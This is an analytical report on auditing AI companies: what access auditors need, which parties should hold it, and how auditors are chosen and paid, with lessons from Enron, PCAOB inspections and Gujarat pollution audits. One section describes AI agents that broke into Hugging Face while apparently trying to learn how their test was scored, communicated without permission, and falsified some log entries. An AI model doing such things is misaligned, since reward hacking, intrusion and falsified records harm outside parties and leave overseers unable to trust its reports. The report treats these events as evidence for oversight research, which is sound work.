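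The auditor also has to know whether the logs are complete. To check, the auditor can send 100 voting questions from ordinary accounts during October and look for them in the company's logs afterwards. If all 100 are there, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that less than about 3 per cent of voters' questions are missing. This holds only if the test questions resemble voters' questions and the company couldn't recognise them as tests.

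### Access to people

Documents and logs are hard to use without someone to explain them. Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is the same as giving them nothing, because "they can't get anything done". He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

Staff interviews let an auditor check the claim that somebody updates the voting chatbot's deadlines within a day of a legal change. They may reveal that the team named in the written policy has since been dissolved, or that the update usually waits until Monday. Interviews can't establish how many wrong answers the chatbot gave before an update. Staff may also be mistaken or give the answer their employer wants, so the auditor should compare what they say with dated records.

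### METR's investigation at OpenAI

An investigation in summer 2026 drew on both logs and conversations with staff. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing an agent's actions and raw reasoning. The three researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

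From these records, the investigators could estimate that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The records also included the agents' reasoning, which suggested that their main aim was to learn how their test was scored, and that many recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. Hugging Face's own records could show an intrusion, but not this reasoning. Conclusions about motive still need caution because, as Casper and colleagues note, a model's account of a decision doesn't always match how the decision was made.

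Conversations with staff improved the evidence. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts. On their second visit, they learned that OpenAI had collected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could leave out agents that had communicated but not attacked. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To test whether the collection was complete, METR took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent action behind each one. It estimated that the transcripts contained just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

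The records had other weaknesses. Most transcripts were missing a small part, and in about 7 per cent, agents had falsified some entries. The investigators found only small-scale falsification, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden changes. They had too much text to read, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents made errors, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Using another developer's model might have been less risky.

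OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could not query the main model behind the attack, and OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it.

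The work was an investigation rather than an audit, because the seven questions set no standard for OpenAI to meet. It provides good evidence about what the agents did but much weaker evidence about whether it could happen again.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues connect access to confidence through four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They apply these to audits of whole companies, in which the evidence accumulates from one level to the next:

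| Level | Duration | Typical evidence | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several model versions, with safeguards on or off; company statements; a few interviews | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
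| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; incident records; interviews across departments | The company's test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All model internals and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception |
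| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks of hardware; unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI (systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimated that AAL-2 would become feasible in early to mid-2026 with enough investment, but that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take until 2027 or longer. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the highest levels.

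AAL-1 is a low minimum because the auditor takes most company statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call such work an audit. The investigation at OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into any level. Its transcripts and interviews were closer to the evidence for AAL-2, but it lasted six days and covered one incident.

The levels are also a poor guide to the access an auditor needs to check a narrow claim. The typical evidence for AAL-1 and AAL-2 doesn't include a sample of users' conversations, so an auditor could spend months on an AAL-2 audit of the voting chatbot's maker without learning how often the chatbot fails. The auditor would learn more about that rate from a random sample of October's answers, but nothing about the company's security. Diakopoulos argues more generally that access has to match the scope of the audit and the behaviour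 being examined.

### The companies' view

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on outside assessments also links the access assessors need to their purpose. Assessors who confirm a developer's results may need its documents and a model to repeat the tests on. Those who apply their own methods typically need more hands-on use, though a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough for this. A version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". The report says that assessors should receive only "the minimum information necessary" and that training data and weights should be protected.

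This would be enough for some claims. An auditor can check whether the chatbot gives the right deadline for Ohio without seeing the weights. Google went further in 2021, telling EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's position is reasonable for claims about typical answers, but not for claims about training data or what a model could do after retraining.

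The main difficulty with a rule of minimum access is that someone has to decide what is necessary before the auditor has seen the evidence. The investigators at OpenAI realised that their first set of transcripts was inadequate only after working with it and asking how it was made. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that, in practice, developers decide who receives access and in what form. Brundage and colleagues also want access to be proportionate, but they call for independent mediation of disputes and for auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Those rules would give a company less reason to define "necessary" narrowly.

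### Protecting weights, secrets and conversations

Companies have good reason to limit access, because anyone who obtained a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. To prevent this, a company can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors send programs to run there. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors first develop their tests on a mock model. The results also need checking before they leave the server, because some internal values would let a skilled person reconstruct parts of the model. Even word probabilities can reveal details of its size and design.

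In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported a trial of a secure environment in which evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' test prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute headed by Miles Brundage, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model.

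The trial used an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted while it works. Both sides first approved the code that would run, and the hardware produced evidence that the enclave was running that code. The enclave then received the encrypted weights and prompts, and in AVERI's test only AVERI could decrypt the answers. An earlier trial by Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024 used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, which makes the software for these trials.

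MINT Research notes that AVERI could not inspect all the code and that Google's own services helped to verify the enclave, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. It also notes that the evaluators saw only the model's answers, so the trial made black-box testing more secure without giving them white-box access. Nobody published a safety score for the model. The encryption added less than 5 per cent to the computing work, and most of the cost was in legal agreements and code review.

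An auditor who works for several developers could, even by accident, pass on trade secrets such as training methods, data and unreleased plans. A company can reduce this risk by having auditors read documents on site, in a supervised room, on its own computers and under a confidentiality agreement. Nuclear inspection provides a precedent, as the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

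Users' private conversations need a different remedy because users have not agreed to let an auditor read them. The company can redact names, addresses and other identifying details, but if it removes the address from "Where do I vote if I live at...?", the auditor can no longer tell whether the answer was right. Replacing the address with the voting precinct would usually preserve enough information to check the answer.

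Totals, such as "14 wrong answers out of 20,000 in Ohio", protect users better than full logs, but an auditor who receives only totals has to trust the company's grading. *Access Denied* (2025), on audits of algorithms for bias, describes a similar case in which auditors receive only counts of right and wrong decisions for each group and can neither see individual records nor query the model. For the voting claim, it would be better to run the auditor's own grader on the full logs inside a secure environment and release only the totals. A few auditors bound by confidentiality could then read the flagged conversations, along with a random sample of the rest to look for errors the grader missed.

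## Which parties should hold audit access

Anyone can ask a chatbot when the polls close, but a company won't share its users' conversations with everyone who wants to check the answers. Each extra person with deep access adds to the risk of a leak. Potential auditors also differ in their skills, whom they depend on and what they tend to look for, so two auditors with the same access may report different problems.

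*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, warns that outside assessors may overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, for example, appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit of the voting chatbot could fail in all three ways. The auditor might inspect the table of deadlines and ignore the model, test the chatbot's security without asking it about polling hours, or issue a certificate that the company displays next to wrong answers.

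### Commercial audit firms

Large accounting firms have many staff who know how to handle confidential records and test whether people follow a procedure. Checking whether the chatbot company updated its deadlines on time would be routine work for them. *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations*, from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, cites a comment in which the accounting firm PwC recommended that companies should have to disclose third-party assurance or state that there has been none. PwC would profit from this rule because it sells assurance, but election officials would at least learn whether anyone had checked a chatbot.

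The main reason to doubt the accounting firms is that EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give assurance about the platforms' algorithms in their first DSA audits. A firm can make up for missing skills by working with specialists, as Schellman does on AIUC-1 certificates, but a close business relationship with the auditee is harder to fix.

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first outside evaluator to work inside the company. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture's staff will red-team Anthropic's newest models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which no non-profit evaluator is likely to match. But Anthropic pays for the work, and Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's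 programming tool, Claude Code.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture may be large enough not to need Anthropic's money, but it has an interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic. Stanciuc adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Until Accenture and Anthropic publish such terms, outsiders can't tell whether the arrangement mainly protects the public or Anthropic.

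### Specialist non-profits

METR is the best-known non-profit evaluator of advanced AI, and it has been willing to publish unfavourable conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems doing AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. A general audit firm might have confirmed that the survey took place and that the report quoted it correctly, but it takes a specialist to judge that the survey provides little evidence about risk.

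Specialists in a small field, however, tend to know the people they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Many assessors are also so small that they risk depending financially on the companies whose products they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

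METR has good safeguards against financial influence. It is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use large amounts of free credit for running the companies' models. METR also promises to reduce conflicts of interest from social ties where possible and disclose the rest. Disclosure doesn't remove those ties, so METR's published criticism is better evidence of its independence than its policies are. Readers still cannot know what an evaluator with fewer social ties to the companies would have added.

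Companies also worry that an evaluator with several clients will leak secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

These precautions matter because METR works with competing companies at the same time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. It also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. An evaluator who works inside one company can't compare that risk across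 companies.

METR chooses its work according to its mission, which is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. That mission doesn't cover errors such as a wrong registration deadline. If governments relied on METR alone, they would risk the neglect of everyday harms that CDT warns about, however good METR's work was.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) don't depend on AI companies for business, and they can work with secret information about cyberattacks and weapons that a government would not share with a private auditor. The European think tank interface recommends that EU countries consider setting up or expanding such institutes, and also use grants and competitions to build a market of private assessors.

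So far, the institutes have depended largely on the companies' cooperation. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The British institute also needs the companies' consent, and its access can be brief. It had only a few days to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company can also refuse. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for British testing in September. The refusal led to fears in the UK that only the US government would review the most advanced systems.

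A legal duty to give access would secure access for auditors, but it wouldn't make the audit criteria public. After the Trump administration declined to publish its framework for AI security, prominent organisations from the left and the right jointly asked for its release. If a government keeps its criteria secret, the public can't judge a favourable result, even if the tests were excellent.

A government institute that audited the voting chatbot would also have a conflict of interest, because its own ministers might be candidates in the election. This matters little for a registration deadline, which anyone can check against the law, but a great deal for an answer about whether the government has kept its promises. An institute would do better to audit dangerous capabilities, where its secret information is useful and party politics is less likely to affect the grading.

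Governments also get expertise from other evaluators. The UK institute is among METR's funders and partners, and the EU's AI Office pays METR for technical advice on the risk of losing control of AI. Such contracts give an institute skills it lacks, but two reviews that appear separate may then rely on the same few people.

### Vetted researchers and Article 40

University researchers usually have no contract to renew with the company they audit, and other academics can criticise their methods. They usually struggle to get data, but Article 40 of the DSA gives them a legal way to obtain it from very large platforms and search engines, which will include ChatGPT from January 2027.

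Under Article 40(4), researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also explain why they need the data and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides. Researchers in other countries can apply through their own coordinator, which assesses the application first and then passes it on. OpenAI's EU company is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide on requests about ChatGPT.

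If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request for the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. Unlike with voluntary access, the company does not choose the researcher or the question.

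The research must help to detect and understand systemic risks in the EU or to assess the company's measures against them. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of AlgorithmWatch, the non-profit that tested Bing Chat. It is using vetted access to investigate whether AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, harm media pluralism by drawing clicks away from news sites.

A researcher could ask OpenAI what share of election questions in each EU language ChatGPT answered without searching the web, or request the results of OpenAI's own tests of voting answers. The most valuable data would be a random sample of real questions and answers with personal details removed, which would let the researcher estimate the failure rate voters experienced. But OpenAI might object that conversations are too private to share, and it's unclear how the Irish regulator would respond. It's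 also unsettled whether the rules cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching.

Article 40(12) lets researchers, including those at non-profits, get data without being vetted if it is publicly accessible on the service's interface. On a social network, this means millions of posts, but most of what people see on ChatGPT is private, so there is much less to collect. The provision may be more useful if regulators decide that it covers answers to a researcher's own automated questions. Researchers might then avoid the CAPTCHAs that interrupted AlgorithmWatch's test of Bing Chat.

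Vetted access is too slow for some purposes. A researcher who applies in September is unlikely to have results before a vote in November. Other auditors could still use the findings to weight their samples for the next election.

### Journalists, civil society and a legal safe harbour

Journalists and campaign groups often ask questions that no company would pay an auditor to ask and no regulator has yet thought of. Using only public access, they have found high error rates in chatbots' answers about news and elections. A company can object to giving them more access on the grounds that newspapers are poorly suited to storing private conversations and that journalists gain from finding striking failures.

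There are good reasons not to give journalists logs or weights, and they don't need either to show that a chatbot gives voters wrong instructions. They do need to be able to test the public product without losing their accounts or being sued. A journalist can ask a chatbot when the polls close without breaking any rules, but asking it to write a fake official notice with a false closing time probably breaks the company's terms of use, even if the journalist only wants to know whether the safeguards work.

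Stanford HAI pointed out in 2024 that people who look for software security flaws have established reporting channels, legal protections and rewards known as bug bounties, while outside testers of general-purpose AI generally lacked all three.

Shayne Longpre and his co-authors proposed a two-part remedy the same year. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its system in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from being suspended for the testing. The technical part matters because a suspension can end a study in a day, even if the company never goes to court.

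Companies may object that anyone caught misusing a chatbot could claim to be a researcher. The proposal reduces this risk by attaching conditions to the protection, so it would not cover a tester who published working instructions for a weapon instead of reporting the flaw. If the company alone decides who acted in good faith, it can withdraw protection from testers who embarrass it, so Longpre and his co-authors suggested independent review of researchers or a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

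At the time of the proposal, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already had some protections for security research, but Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Protection for finding stolen data or a way into a company's servers also may not cover tests for bias or false voting instructions. A journalist who plans to test a chatbot's safeguards would therefore be wise to get written confirmation that the company's current terms cover the project.

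### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. To let outsiders verify a slowdown, he proposed that each frontier company give a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees. In the passage that Gyges quotes, the evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of their training process. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step whatever other companies did.

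Under the main terms Krywko describes, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

An evaluator who is present every day doesn't have to know in advance which records to request. An embedded team could learn about a gap like the one in the first set of OpenAI transcripts through ordinary conversation. It could also read drafts and private reports and compare them with what the company tells the public.

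*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but only someone with access to the private report could see how close the estimate was to two.

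#### Cultural capture

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks that working alongside employees makes evaluators less willing to criticise. He told Krywko that evaluators get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and find that the staff have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

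Amodei's safeguards don't address this. A right to publish protects an evaluator who wants to criticise the company, but it has no effect on one who has come to share the company's view. Evaluators could limit the problem by rotating staff, much as US rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years. They could also ask colleagues who have never worked at the company to review the draft report. The drawback of both measures is that each newcomer needs time to learn how the company works.

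Amodei compares his plan to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. The comparison supports the claim that embedded outsiders can learn things that visitors miss, but it fails on authority, because bank supervisors work for the state and a bank can't make them leave. Gyges argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. An evaluator in that position can warn the public but can't make the company change anything, and has reason to worry about losing access after a harsh report.

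Another weakness is the small number of evaluators. Chiodo says that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. By that standard, a handful of evaluators can cover only a small part of a frontier company's work. This is less serious if they publish which parts they examined and make no claims about the rest.

#### What Anthropic has put into practice

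Anthropic has partly carried out the plan. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It also named Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Amodei had proposed such access for every frontier company, but this announcement covered only Anthropic.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance,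 such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

This is a clear improvement on earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three METR researchers had based their review only on the company's internal risk report, so they had less to reveal.

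Evaluators need more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. If six people reach a conclusion from private conversations and internal tools, nobody else can repeat their work unless they record it carefully.

#### Redaction

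Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical. METR's first large assessment from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, provides some evidence on both points.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have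 been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

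One of Amodei's safeguards seems to have worked, because METR was able to publish a conclusion that Anthropic might not have liked. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

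Edwards was also partly right, because keeping information from competitors is a commercial aim, even if Anthropic also believes that faster competitors would make AI more dangerous. METR writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. Future reports will show whether the narrower terms make a difference. Much depends on how Anthropic interprets "proprietary", which could cover most of what an embedded evaluator learns.

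Chiodo's conclusion goes too far, since no responsible auditor would publish users' conversations or a method for getting round a model's safeguards. It matters more whether readers can still judge an audit's conclusion after the redactions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that readers may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. When evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which of them are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The November assessment falls well short of this high standard, more because of Anthropic's choice than METR's.

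Where secrecy is unavoidable, a second evaluator could read the full report and say whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion. METR did something similar for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), when Anthropic gave it the unredacted text of the company's own report and METR reviewed both the redactions and the argument. A government institute could do the same for METR's reports, which would give readers a second opinion without giving competitors the evidence.

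### Dividing the work

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its evaluations and risk reports. One evaluator is better than none, but it can't supply all the skills that different claims require, and nobody else would be there to notice its mistakes. Several evaluators with narrower access can cover more, provided the company does not choose all of them.

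To test the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 voting answers are wrong, the company could hire an audit firm to draw a random sample of October's conversations and have election lawyers grade it. Vetted academics could then repeat the work on a second sample, while journalists test the public product as the election approaches. Embedded evaluators might help confirm that the logs are complete, but their time would be better spent on questions that nobody else can examine.

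No law or standard divides the work as the table does. It is an original analysis based on the strengths and weaknesses described above.

| Party | Question it is best placed to answer | Access it needs | What others have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial audit firm | Did staff update voting deadlines on time and correct reported errors? | Internal records, logs and interviews | How the model behaves |
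| Specialist non-profit | Could the model be hiding abilities or acting against its developer's intentions? | Internal models and their raw reasoning | Everyday harms, such as wrong deadlines |
| Government institute | Could the model help with a major cyberattack or a weapon? | Models before release, with safeguards on and off | Answers about politics and the government itself |
| Vetted academics | How often do real users get wrong answers, and in which languages? | Redacted samples of conversations, and totals | Whether the result still holds after an update |
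| Journalists and civil society | Does the public product give voters wrong instructions today? | The public product and a safe harbour | The failure rate in real use |
| Embedded evaluators | Does the company's public account match its internal evidence? | The same access as the company's own risk teams | Whether redactions or friendships have softened the report |

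## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

The chatbot company picks the firm that audits its voting claim, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The auditor has a conflict of interest, because it may lose that work to a more lenient competitor if it gives an unfavourable opinion. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

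A conflict of interest can affect an audit even when the auditor is honest. Before signing a contract, the company being audited could ask three firms how they would define a wrong answer, then hire the one that would ignore omissions. The definition can change the result greatly, as it did in Forum AI's audit of election answers.

Some evidence of the effect comes from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

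An evaluator who takes no fee still faces pressure from the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI evaluators depend on developers for access to future models, which may discourage them from publishing harsh findings.

### Enron and the rules that followed

Enron, an energy company, used partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. In November 2001, Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by almost $600 million, and it went bankrupt the next month.

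Andersen staff shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling certain services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, to the companies they audit. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, now hires the auditor and sets the fee. The Act also created the PCAOB to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wanted to require companies to change audit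 firms periodically as well, but Congress did not do so.

Companies still pay their own auditors under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the Act funds the auditors' supervisor differently. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on public companies and securities brokers, and no company can reduce its share by complaining about an inspection.

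### What the inspections have found

The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 public clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Its most serious findings concern audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Such a finding doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte.

Two decades after the reforms, such findings were still common. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), inspectors found these deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in both 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Other firms did much worse, raising the rate the PCAOB reported for all inspected firms to 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged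 for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) puts the share of inspected brokerage audits with faults at 66 per cent in 2025. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so these figures do not estimate the rate for all audits.

The sudden improvement at the largest firms could mean better audits or weaker inspections. The CLS article puts the probability of a fall as large as the latest one occurring by chance at 1 in 14,000, and questions whether all four firms improved so much at once. In the months before the results came out, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Enforcement had also slowed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the PCAOB's chair left in July, and five afterwards.

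None of this proves that anyone softened the findings. The inspection process is confidential, and the CLS article acknowledges that its suspicion is speculative. The calculation rules out luck, but not a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Still, outsiders could notice and question the fall only because the law requires the PCAOB to publish its inspection reports. If an AI regulator inspected auditors without publishing its reports, outsiders could not detect a similar fall.

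### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on payment and selection comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories with a high potential for pollution must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test another system in two industrial regions, randomly assigning about half of the 473 eligible factories to it.

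For those factories, the researchers changed four things. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were close to these back-checks. The other factories kept the old system, but late in the second year the researchers ran back-checks there too, to see how honestly auditors were reporting under it.

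They were not honest. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system put only 7 per cent of factories above the legal limit, while the back-checks put 59 per cent above it. Many auditors apparently wrote down a number just under the limit, as the share of particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit suggests:

| System | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
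| Random assignment, pooled pay and back-checks | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

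The factories also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system six months after the last audits. This result is less certain than the one on reporting, because a few very dirty factories account for much of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator.

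The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still make up the readings.

Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from Duflo and her colleagues' research centre, J-PAL, describes software introduced in 2015 that assigns the auditors so that neither factories nor officials can choose them. The factories pay a fixed price.

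### Whether it would work for AI companies

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and few organisations can audit them. Random assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing a critical auditor. But with so few auditors on the list, a developer could instead lobby the regulator to remove one it disliked.

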